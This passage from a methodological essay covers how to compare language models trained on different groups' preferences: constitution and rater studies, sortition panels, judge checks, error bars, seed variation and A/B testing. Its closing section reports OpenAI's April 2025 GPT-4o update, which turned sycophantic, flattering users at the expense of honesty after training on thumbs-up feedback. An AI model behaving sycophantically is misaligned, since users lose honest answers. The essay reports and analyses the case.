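Here $G$ is the set of opinion groups, which Polis forms by clustering people who vote alike, and $P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$ is the estimated probability that a random member of group $g$ agrees with statement $s$. There were two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 50% in the smaller one would score 0.475, well below the 0.723 cut-off, even though almost four in five voters agree with it. A statement with 86% support in both groups would score 0.74 and pass. The formula protects the smaller group, but it also excludes most of what the two groups disagree about from the constitution.

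Anthropic's existing constitution, which served as the "Standard" arm, contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. Matching the number of ideas is the equivalent of matching the number of preference pairs.

Both models had the same pre-training data, human feedback on helpfulness, training settings, number of steps, random seeds and mix of prompts. The researchers also tested Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial model of the same size and architecture. They used it only to check that their training had worked, because it had product features that the other two lacked.

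The constitutions differed in more than their source. Huang and colleagues merged public statements that made the same point, so that repeated ideas would not get extra weight. They left the Standard constitution as it was, with the word "harmless" appearing six times. The public principles mostly encourage good behaviour, while the Standard ones mostly discourage bad behaviour. Training another model on the Standard constitution, after the same merging and rewording, would have shown how much of the difference between the models was due to editing.

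Other features of the design probably made the effect smaller. About half the concepts appeared in both constitutions, and both arms used the same human feedback on helpfulness. The shared training prompts had been collected to provoke harmful answers, and Huang and colleagues suggest that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have worked better. For example, a principle about adapting to people with disabilities will have little effect if it is relevant to few of the prompts. Tailoring the prompts for only one arm would have spoiled the comparison, so it would be fairer to write prompts for both constitutions and use the combined set in both arms.

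The two models were about equally capable. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the public model scored 72.3% and the Standard model 72.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 85.6% and 85.2%, respectively.

The two models differed more on BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on a stereotype when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, with one of the larger gaps on disability. The nine results all come from the same two models, so they are not independent, and the 1-in-512 chance of winning nine fair coin tosses does not apply. A single tendency, such as a greater readiness to say that a question can't be answered, could lower all nine bias scores. Huang and colleagues report one model for each constitution, so readers cannot tell whether the constitution or chance produced such a tendency.

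There is some evidence of this habit in the results on OpinionQA, a set of questions from US opinion surveys. A model's representativeness for a group measures how closely its answers match the group's. The public model, which was trained on principles from the American public, scored two to three points lower than the Standard model for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had asked for an impartial model, and an impartial model doesn't answer surveys the way people do, so similarity to a public's opinions is a poor measure of whether a model follows that public's wishes.

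People also compared the models directly, in 500 conversations for each pair of models, and Huang and colleagues converted their choices into Elo scores. On helpfulness, the public model scored 6 and the Standard model 8, well within the margin of error of about 9. On the other measure, the public model scored 0 and the Standard model 22, which corresponds to the Standard model winning about 53% of the time. It is unclear what this second measure was, because Huang and colleagues call it harmfulness in the results table and harmlessness in the text, then conclude that people found the Standard model slightly more helpful. It was most likely harmlessness, since raters were choosing the response they preferred. That would mean the public's principles made the model very slightly worse at avoiding harm.

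Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measured whether either model followed its constitution. To look for signs of this, two of them read both constitutions and wrote prompts they expected to bring out differences. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. This fits the public's emphasis on objectivity. Because the prompts were designed to find differences, the examples show that the models can differ in the expected direction, but not how often they do.

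### Groups of raters across seven models

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the raters instead of the principles. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers generated the answers with a small model without safety filtering, sometimes instructing it to answer as, for example, a Republican voter or an empathetic person. The 1,761 answers therefore expressed different values, which gave raters more reason to disagree.

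Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% is a reduction in odds, based on an odds ratio of 0.82 in a regression. If a woman had a 50% chance of giving an answer a toxicity rating above a certain level, a comparable man would have a chance of about 45%.

The researchers compared models trained on ratings from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from White and Black participants. Both groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. The researchers turned each group's ratings into preference pairs, trained a model on them with DPO, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the trained model's answers. They repeated this with seven starting models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and pooled the results. They also compared different ways of handling the ratings, without splitting the raters into groups.

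| What differed between the two arms | Quality scored | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| White or Black participants' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| Five-point or two-point rating scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| All ratings or the majority's rating | Toxicity | 0.084 |
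| All ratings or unanimous ratings only | Toxicity | 0.203 |

Toxicity is scored from 0 to 1. Each answer is marked as emotionally aware or not, so a difference of 0.049 means about five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred. The models trained on ratings from women, White participants and liberals had lower toxicity or higher emotional awareness than the models they were compared with.

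These results are more reliable than those from a single pair of runs because the comparison was repeated on seven models. All seven were "uncensored" models, made or altered to refuse less, so there was plenty of toxicity to remove. Training on all the ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's, so most of the effect was common to both groups.

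Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices had stronger effects than the choice of group, but the evidence for this is mixed. They report the group effects in percentage points and the technical effects as relative gains, such as 22% for the five-point scale over the two-point one. That 22% is a gain of 4.4 percentage points, which is within the range of the group effects. The gaps between methods of handling disagreement are clearly larger, but the datasets behind them also differed in size.

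The arm that kept every rating had 5,475 ratings, while the majority-vote arm had only one label for each of the 1,761 answers. The consensus arm kept only the answers on which all raters agreed, which was roughly 260, since raters disagreed on about 85% of them. This arm lowered toxicity by only 0.039, which may be due more to the shortage of data than to the value of disagreement. The two-point scale also lost some data because it dropped every neutral rating.

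Another arm offers a rough check on this. It used one randomly chosen rater's score for each answer, so it had as many labels as the majority-vote arm but involved no voting or averaging. It lowered toxicity by 0.146, compared with 0.158 for majority vote, so individual ratings did no better than the majority's when the number of labels was equal. A fifth arm averaged the ratings for each answer, which also left one label per answer, and lowered toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as using all the ratings. Averaging uses every rater's score and keeps the intermediate grades, whereas a majority vote can discard both. Someone running a panel would probably do better to avoid discarding ratings, and averaging them seems to lose little.

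The group comparisons have a different weakness. Ali and colleagues point out that all participants rated answers from the same pool, but each person saw only five. The 138 Black participants therefore gave at most 690 ratings for toxicity and 690 for emotional awareness. If the White group's 690 ratings fell on answers at random, only about a third of the answers in one arm would also be in the other. The arms therefore differed in the texts they trained on as well as in whose ratings they used, and the cancellation described earlier would apply to only part of the data. Even with equal numbers of ratings, the groups may also have differed in other ways. For example, conservatives in the sample may have differed from liberals in age or country.

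Black participants and conservatives had rated the answers as more emotionally aware than White participants and liberals had, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. One possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini did the scoring. Its agreement with two human experts was 85% on a sample of 50 answers, but the groups did not rate the models. If GPT-4o-mini's ratings of emotional awareness are closer to those of White liberals, a model trained on White liberals' ratings would score higher even if each group preferred its own model. Having every group rate every model would show whether this is the case.

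### A panel chosen by lottery

Citizens' assemblies often choose members by sortition, a lottery with quotas that make the assembly resemble the population. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied sortition to PRISM, an existing preference dataset. They started with the 1,394 people who had provided usable ratings and set quotas to match US adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

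Many different panels of 145 would meet the quotas. The lottery assigns these panels probabilities that make the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. This gives each rater $i$ a selection probability $\pi_i$.

Sana and colleagues used these probabilities in two ways. For the "hard panel", they drew one panel and trained only on its members' pairs. For the "soft panel", they kept everyone's pairs but weighted each rater by $\pi_i$. Let $D_i$ be the average DPO loss on rater $i$'s pairs, so that someone who rated a hundred pairs counts no more than someone who rated ten. If $p(S)$ is the probability that the lottery draws panel $S$, each panel has $k = 145$ members and the pool has $n$ raters, then

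$$\sum_{S} p(S)\sum_{i \in S}\frac{D_i}{k} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_i D_i}{k}$$

The left side is the hard panel's loss, averaged over all panels the lottery could draw. The right side is the soft panel's loss. They are equal because the lottery puts rater $i$ on the panel with probability $\pi_i$. Using the soft panel therefore trains the model on all possible panels at once.

Of the two other arms, one trained on the full pool without weights and the other on US-Rep, a subset that PRISM's creators had marked as representative of the United States. All four arms started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained for 3,538 steps with the same $\beta$ and learning rate.

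Sana and colleagues compared the models using the 75-clause public constitution from Huang and colleagues' study. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, and every model answered all 3,000. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question by how well they fitted the clause. It ranked each set five times, with the answers in a different order each time. This comes closer to measuring adherence to a constitution than anything in the original study.

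| Arm | Raters | Pairs | Approximate passes through the data | Each rater's pairs averaged first | Other models beaten, on average (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | Yes | 2.46 |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | Not mentioned | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | Yes | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | No | 1.93 |
| Starting model | None | None | None | None | 1.49 |

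In direct comparisons, the hard panel's model beat the full pool's model 61.8% of the time, and the soft panel's model beat it 52.0% of the time. The margins of error were about 1.5 percentage points, but they reflect only the variation between rankings of answers, not the variation from the lottery or from training. The order was the same with Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on the choice of model. It could still depend on the choice of panel, which was a single draw.

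Sana and colleagues attribute the gains to representativeness, but the arms with the fewest pairs did best, which suggests another explanation. All arms trained for the same number of steps, so the hard panel's model trained on each pair about 20 times and the full pool's model trained on each pair twice. The starting model had no training as a chat assistant, and many of the constitution's clauses reward qualities that make any answer better, such as clarity and concision. Repeated training on a small set of conversations may simply have taught the model to chat better.

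The comparison between the two panel arms points the same way. The equation says that the soft panel pursues the same goal as the average hard panel. If representativeness were the main cause, the soft panel's model should do about as well as a typical hard panel's. In fact it was only slightly better than the full pool's model. Most of the hard panel's advantage must therefore come from something else, such as the repetition or a lucky draw. (The equation applies to the loss and doesn't guarantee that training ends in the same place, so this is strong evidence rather than proof.)

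Sana and colleagues checked one version of this worry. They measured how far each model's parameters had moved from the starting model, relative to their original size. The hard panel model's parameters had moved by 0.275% and the full pool model's by 0.240%, so the smaller datasets had produced larger changes. They then retrained the hard panel model for 2,200 steps and the US-Rep model for 2,100, which made the distances similar. The ranking stayed the same, and the hard panel's lead over US-Rep shrank only from 0.34 to 0.32 on the scale in the table.

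This rules out the simplest objection, that the hard panel's model won because it had changed more. Repetition could still explain the win, because after 2,200 steps that model had seen each pair more than 12 times. Two models can also change by the same amount in different ways, one getting better at conversation and the other shifting towards a particular set of values.

It is also doubtful how well the hard panel represents the American public. The panel matched Americans on traits such as age and religion, but only 56 of its 145 members belonged to PRISM's US sample, while 27 were from the UK and the rest were from elsewhere. Yet its model followed an American constitution better than the model trained on US-Rep did. Sana and colleagues suggest that this is because the lottery covers rare groups better. Another possible explanation is that US-Rep had more pairs and so fewer repetitions.

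The soft panel is the fairest test because it used the same number of pairs and steps as the full pool. But its loss differed from the full pool's in two ways. It averaged each rater's pairs first, and it weighted raters by their selection probability. Part of the 52% could therefore come from reducing the influence of people who supplied many pairs. An arm that averaged each rater's pairs but weighted all raters equally would separate the two effects.

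The most useful arm that Sana and colleagues don't report would be a model trained on data from 145 people drawn from the pool at random, without quotas, for the same number of steps and with the same averaging. It would match the hard panel's small dataset size and repetition but not its demographic balance. A single random panel could give an unusual result by chance, so it would be better to draw ten random panels and ten hard panels and compare the two sets of models. PRISM is public and each of the original runs used a single GPU, so a university group could run this experiment.

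## Measuring the difference and judging whether it is real

After training the arms, the developer gives them the same prompts and compares their answers. The differences the developer can detect depend first on what they measure.

### What to measure

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions with fixed options | A shift in stated opinion, in a form that allows comparison with people's answers | Tone, balance and evasion, and whether the shift appears in ordinary conversation |
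| Stance of free-text answers | Which side the model takes when a user asks | How it argues; a fair two-sided answer and a refusal can both count as neutral |
| Pairwise ranking | Small differences that show only when a judge sees two answers together | What the difference consists of, and whether either answer is good |
| Adherence to a written principle | Whether the model does the particular thing the panel asked for | Changes that no principle mentions |

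Survey questions are easy to score because the model picks from a fixed list of options. But the order of the options can affect the model's choice as much as their content does. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on different mixtures of OpinionQA answers typical of Democrats and Republicans. With more Democratic answers in the training data, the models' own answers became more Democratic. But when they listed the same options in reverse order, the direction of the effect usually reversed too. The models seem to have learned to pick certain option numbers.

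A panel's free-text data would probably not teach that habit, but three ordinary instruction-tuned models were also unstable. When the options were reversed, their answers to about half the questions differed from those under other layouts. A survey comparison should therefore show the options in both orders. The scoring formula also matters. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that two common measures of the distance between models' and people's answers correlated only weakly with each other.

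A model's short answers can also be a poor guide to its long ones. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) gave models from five families 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who eats your food without asking. For the short answers, the model chose one of two actions, and the researchers used its choices to estimate how strongly it favoured each of 301 values. For the long answers, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those it valued most, and GPT-4o identified the values behind each argument. The estimates from short and long answers correlated only weakly. Answers with five arguments also matched the longer ones poorly, but answers with 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other.

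Some of this mismatch may come from the method, since choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks. The mismatch is still a good reason to test models on answers of the length users normally get. Bhatia and colleagues stopped each answer after 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, so their stance labels would not reflect any verdict that came later.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) makes a similar case against questionnaires by comparing a model's questionnaire answers with how likely it is to give various plausible replies to real users' queries. A developer can test whether the format matters by presenting the same situations to the model in several ways. *STONIC* (2026) does this with 5,144 situations, asking models to rate an option on its own, choose between options in both orders, and respond freely.

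Another problem arises when researchers score each survey question separately. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a small model answer like ten demographic groups. The first was to instruct the model to answer as a member of the group, and the second was to use OpinionGPT, which has a separate version for each group, fine-tuned on Reddit posts. On 193 World Values Survey questions, OpinionGPT's answers were closer than the instructed model's to those of eight of the ten groups.

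The researchers then tested whether the models reproduced the links between people's answers. If the groups that care most about family also have the most respect for authority, for example, the models of those groups should show the same link. For every pair of questions with ordered answers, the researchers calculated a correlation across the ten groups, then compared the models' correlations with people's. A perfect match would score 1. OpinionGPT scored 0.09 and the instructed model 0.158, while two random halves of the human data scored 0.999 against each other.

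OpinionGPT was therefore better on individual questions but slightly worse on how the answers fitted together. The ranking of the two methods is uncertain because OpinionGPT's correlations were slightly closer in size to people's, but both methods were far from the human pattern. This test needs models of several groups, so it suits a project that trains an arm for each group better than one with only two arms.

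Rankings have a different weakness, because one answer always comes first even if none is good. When Sana and colleagues ranked five answers by how well they fitted a clause, the top answer could still have broken the clause. For a panel that asked for balance, the best main measure is probably the share of answers that set out both sides fairly. The stance distribution and refusal rate would then help show how that share had changed.

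### Checking the judge model

Suppose the arms trained on panel A's and panel B's choices each answer 500 political prompts, and a judge model marks every answer that takes a side. It marks 58% of arm A's answers and 64% of arm B's. This fits the earlier prediction, since panel A liked balanced answers more than panel B did.

The judge could report the same figures even if both arms took sides equally often. Suppose 60% of the answers in each arm take a side, and the judge recognises 90% of those. It also wrongly marks 10% of arm A's balanced answers as taking a side, and 25% of arm B's, because arm B has a blunter tone. It would then report $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1$, or 58%, for arm A and $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.25$, or 64%, for arm B. Across the two arms, the judge's labels would match people's on 87% of the answers, which most developers would find reassuring.

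A judge's errors do less harm if its true-positive and false-positive rates are the same in both arms. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by the gap between those two rates. With rates of 90% and 10%, a true difference of 6 points would be measured as 4.8.

People should therefore check the judge separately on each arm's answers, without knowing which arm each answer came from. To have an 80% chance of telling a false-mark rate of 10% from one of 25%, they would need about 100 balanced answers from each arm, which means checking roughly 250 answers per arm in total. Bhatia and colleagues checked 100 answers, which is too few for this. They found 92% agreement, but the true overall rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 85% to 96%. Two people should also label some of the same answers, because if they often disagree with each other, their disagreements with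 the judge are weaker evidence that the judge is wrong.

A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever it reads first. The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and count a tie if the verdicts differ. With more than two answers, the developer can shuffle them before each judgement. Sana and colleagues did this when they ranked the answers to each question five times, and the rankings agreed well (0.776 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings). Repeating the judgement reduces random error but not bias, since a judge that always rewards length will do so in every repeat. The developer should average the repeats before calculating error bars, because they are not new evidence about the models.

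A second judge model, preferably from another company, can reveal biases specific to the first. Nair and Wang used only GPT-4o and acknowledge that it may have attributed the wrong values to some arguments. But two judges can share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, so a second judge does not replace the human check.

### Error bars for the prompts

Assume now that the judge has passed these checks. Both arms answered the same 500 prompts, so each prompt falls into one of four groups:

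| | Arm B takes a side | Arm B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Arm A takes a side | 250 | 40 |
| Arm A doesn't | 70 | 140 |

The difference between the arms comes entirely from the 110 prompts on which they behave differently. Let $b = 70$ be the number of prompts where only arm B takes a side, $c = 40$ the number where only arm A does, and $n = 500$. The difference and its standard error are

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n} = 0.06, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n} - \hat\Delta^2\right)} \approx 0.021$$

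The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.9 to 10.1 percentage points.

If the developer treated the two sets of answers as unrelated samples, the standard error would be 3.1 points and the interval would just include zero. That calculation counts the differences between prompts as noise, even though both arms received the same prompts. Some questions draw a one-sided answer from almost any model, and pairing removes that shared variation. Without pairing, the developer would need about 1,100 prompts per arm for the same precision. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired calculation wherever it is practical.

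The randomness in a model's answers also adds noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 runs of the same model on the same mathematics test, with the largest on tests of 30 or 40 questions. More prompts or more answers per prompt will reduce this variation. If there are several answers per prompt, the developer should average them before calculating the difference, so that each prompt contributes one difference.

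These formulas assume that the prompts are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose the 500 prompts are 50 questions, each worded in ten ways. If arm B is more one-sided than arm A on one wording of a question about rent control, it is probably more one-sided on the other nine too. With $m$ prompts in each cluster (here, the ten wordings of a question) and a within-cluster correlation of $\rho$ between the differences, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Even a correlation of 0.2 multiplies the variance by 2.8, which widens the interval to between −0.8 and 12.8 points.

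Miller gives a clustered standard error that is calculated directly from the data, without assuming a value for $\rho$. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as simple ones. The clusters should match the claim the developer wants to make. Bhatia and colleagues' 550 prompts cover 11 topics with 50 questions each, so a claim about political topics in general would rest on 11 topics rather than 550 independent questions.

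### Variation between training runs

The interval of 1.9 to 10.1 points describes how these two models would differ on other prompts of the same kind. The developer wants to know what the panels' choices do to a model, and retraining on the same choices with a new seed would produce a different model. If $R$ pairs of arms answer the same $N$ prompts, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly

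$$\text{Var}(\hat\Delta) \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{N}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is how much the difference varies from one pair of training runs to another, and $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is how much it varies from prompt to prompt. Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. With one pair of arms and a million prompts, the developer would know almost exactly how those two models differ and still not know whether another pair would differ in the same way. The prompt-level error bars also give no hint of the problem, because $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ cannot be estimated from one pair.

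Suppose the developer trains the arms with three different seeds, and the differences are 6, 1 and 2 points. Their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is about 2.6, so the standard error is $2.6/\sqrt{3}$, or 1.5. Three values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 4.30, and the interval is about −3.6 to 9.6 points. The 6-point difference that looked convincing on 500 prompts may have been largely luck, although the data are also consistent with a true effect larger than 6 points. If further pairs gave the same mean and spread, six pairs in total would be enough for the interval to exclude zero. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true 3-point effect, the developer would need about ten.

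Comparing arms within each seed helps most when they share something that varies between seeds. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compares each DPO model with the SFT model from the same seed, and the gain in score varied across five seeds by much less than its average. Two arms that start from the same SFT model, trained anew for each seed, would benefit similarly. If the arms share little, it may be better to treat the six models as two groups of three, because the multiplier then falls to 2.78.

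Published measurements of seed variation are scarce, which *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) attributes to the cost of training. The most relevant measurements come from Liu and colleagues, who repeated their party experiment with three seeds on three models. They scored each model by how often it matched the Democratic majority's answer, out of all the answers that matched either party's majority. The score's standard deviation across seeds was typically 1.2 to 2.3 points for SFT followed by DPO, 2.3 to 4.2 for SFT alone, and 2.5 to 6.4 for SFT followed by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

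These figures are for single models. The difference between two independently trained models has a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large, or 1.7 to 3.3 points for DPO. A 3-point difference between one pair of DPO arms would therefore be unremarkable, and a 6-point difference would be stronger evidence but still not conclusive if the standard deviation were near 3.3 points. Free-text answers may vary more or less than these multiple-choice ones.

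Refusal and harmfulness scores can also vary considerably between seeds. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three training recipes. The largest gaps between seeds were 8.0 points for refusing harmless requests and 4.1 points for refusing political ones. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five versions of a small Llama model that differed only in seed. That was the most extreme case, and some of the range may have come from random sampling of the answers.

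Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) show in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* how variation between training seeds can mislead a project. They spent weeks improving the data for a model that reasons in Greek, then retrained one configuration with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their reasoning test. The 7.7-point range was larger than any of the effects they had been interpreting, and more than twice the 3.4-point error they had expected from the choice of test questions.

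On the same three models, the typical length of the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, but the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Seed variation in one measure is therefore a poor guide to seed variation in another. Some accuracy scores are very stable. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points across three seeds. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the standard deviation ranged from about 0.3 points on one language task to 4.3 on another, possibly because the stable tasks had more data.

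An overall score can also hide variation in its parts. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, reports two runs of the same preference training that scored 35.0% and 41.5% on one subset of 200 questions, although their overall scores were only 2.5 points apart. A developer who reports results for each political topic should expect those results to vary more between seeds than their average does.

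### Null comparisons

A simple check is to train two arms on the same input with different seeds, then put them through the whole comparison, including the judge. The panel cannot have caused any difference between them, so the result shows how large a difference can arise by chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran this check with their retrained models and had to abandon five conclusions they had already written down. The check does not cover the effect of who happened to be chosen for the panel, which training on a second panel would include.

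One null comparison is not enough. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's first and second runs were 7.5 points apart, but their first and third were only 0.2 points apart, so comparing only the first and third would have made training look almost perfectly repeatable. Several null comparisons can also test the error bars. If the prompt-level 95% intervals exclude zero in far more than 5% of these comparisons, the intervals are too narrow for comparing training data.

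With three runs of each arm, there are 20 ways to divide the six models into two groups of three. If every run of arm B scores higher than every run of arm A, only the real division and its mirror image are that extreme, so a two-sided permutation test gives a p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports this result, even though its arms differed by at least seven times the standard deviation between seeds. A t-test on the same runs gave p-values between 0.003 and 0.008, but it assumes that results are roughly normally distributed, which three runs per arm are too few to confirm. With four runs per arm, the permutation test's lowest possible p-value falls to about 0.03.

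### Many measures and decisions made in advance

A developer who has trained several arms will want to compare them on many values. If there is no real difference on any of 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The paired difference of 6 points has a p-value of about 0.004, which is good evidence if it was the only planned test but does not meet the threshold of 0.0025 for 20 tests.

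Bonferroni's correction is strict, so for an exploratory search it may be better to control the expected share of false findings, as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does. Comparing many arms creates the same problem, because five arms give ten pairs to compare. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to any number of models that answer the same questions, so the developer can first test whether the arms differ at all. None of these corrections helps if the p-values were calculated without accounting for variation between training runs, because the uncorrected p-values will already be too small.

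A developer who chooses the measure after reading the answers will find it hard to count the tests they have run. They may have tried three sets of instructions for the judge and dropped a topic that looked odd, without thinking of these as tests. The prediction written before training should therefore also specify the main measure, the prompts, the judge and its instructions, the number of seeds, and the smallest difference that would matter.

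Kirouane and Petrocheilos also set targets and made predictions before the final stage of their project. One aim was to make the model obey more often when told to think in English. Obedience rose by 9.1 points, and they reported that this fell short of their target, although they could easily have presented it as a success. They had also predicted that choosing the best-structured training examples would beat a random selection by more than 2 points, but the advantage was only 0.5 points.

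The developer can still explore the answers after fixing the main measure. If arm B unexpectedly gives more medical disclaimers, for instance, they can report this as a new hypothesis and test it on fresh prompts and newly trained models.

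## A/B tests with users

Developers run A/B tests to measure how people react to a model's answers, which a judge model's scores don't show. They randomly assign users of a live product to one of two models, record the same reactions in both groups, and compare the averages. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the models.

Here too, an A/B test can isolate the effect of a panel's input only if the two models differ in nothing else. Two product releases usually differ in other ways.

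### Setting up the test

It is usually best to assign each user to one model for the whole test. If the developer assigned each message separately, model B could end up responding to text that model A had written. Assigning whole conversations avoids this, but a chatbot with a memory feature may carry information from one conversation into the next.

Each user's reactions then form a cluster, like different wordings of one question, so the error bars need the same correction. This matters in a test at Meta that Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on a reward for attracting heart reactions (0, 0.1 or 0.3), and randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to the three versions. With a weight of 0, users gave a heart to about 0.1% of the model's messages. In relative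 terms, the rate was 9.7% higher with a weight of 0.1 and 28% higher with a weight of 0.3.

Each version answered at least a million prompts, and Han and colleagues calculated the error bars as if every prompt were independent. The p-value for the 9.7% rise was 0.034. If each user sent ten prompts, and the correlation between one user's reactions were only 0.02, the variance would be 18% larger and the p-value just above 0.05. The 28% rise would remain significant after a much larger correction. Han and colleagues also compare only one model at each weight, so variation between training runs could explain part of the differences. The larger weight had the larger effect, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely.

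The main measure, again fixed in advance, could be the thumbs-up rate. It is easy to interpret, but few users click the button. More users will choose between two answers shown side by side, and the developer can record whether each user returns the next day.

The developer also needs guardrails, which are measures that must not get worse, such as the rate of factual errors. Requiring the whole confidence interval for the change to stay within a set margin is better than checking for a statistically significant decline, which a small test will rarely find. If the margin for factual errors is 2 percentage points and the interval runs from −1 to 3, the new model fails. In Meta's case, an automated helpfulness score fell by 4% for the second version and 16% for the third, so a guardrail on helpfulness might well have ruled out the version that users liked most.

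The test should run for whole weeks, since people may use a chatbot for work on weekdays and for company at weekends, and for long enough that the novelty wears off. The developer should also decide in advance when to stop. Suppose the developer checks the results after each of ten equal batches of data and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. If users like the two models equally, the chance of declaring a winner is about 19% instead of 5%. Requiring a p-value below about 0.011 at every check brings that chance back to 5%. It is simpler to fix an end date and test the main measure only then, though the developer should still withdraw a model early if it proves dangerous.

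### How many users it takes

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 5.0% of the old model's answers, and the developer wants to be able to detect a rise to 5.2%. With the usual 5% significance threshold, an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power) and one answer per user, the number of users needed in each arm is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_B-p_A)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0475+0.0493)}{0.002^2} \approx 190{,}000$$

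The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of users needed.

| Change to detect | Users per arm |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up rate from 5.0% to 6.0% | 8,200 |
| Thumbs-up rate from 5.0% to 5.2% | 190,000 |
| The same 0.2-point rise within a group that makes up 5% of users | 3.8 million |
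| Rate of a rare reaction from 0.100% to 0.104% | 10 million |

A large company can easily find 190,000 users for each arm, but the test will still measure changes in small groups imprecisely. A group that makes up 5% of users would have 9,500 people in each arm, and the 95% interval for the change in its thumbs-up rate would be about ±0.6 percentage points. Suppose that group's rate falls by 0.75 points while everyone else's rises by 0.25. The overall rate still rises by 0.2 points, and the test has about a 30% chance of missing the fall even if the developer looks at the group separately.

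A panel of 1,000 people is far too small for an A/B test of thumbs-up rates. If each arm had 500 people and each person saw one answer, the rate would have to rise from 5% to about 9.6% for the test to have 80% power. Asking the same 1,000 people to choose between two answers is much more efficient, because it could detect a preference of about 54.4% to 45.6%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

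In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after a favourable A/B test. It withdrew the update within days because the new version's responses were sycophantic, aimed at pleasing users at the expense of honesty or their interests.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Another test arm with every change except the new signal would have shown how much of the problem came from users' feedback.

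OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new version generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and report that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

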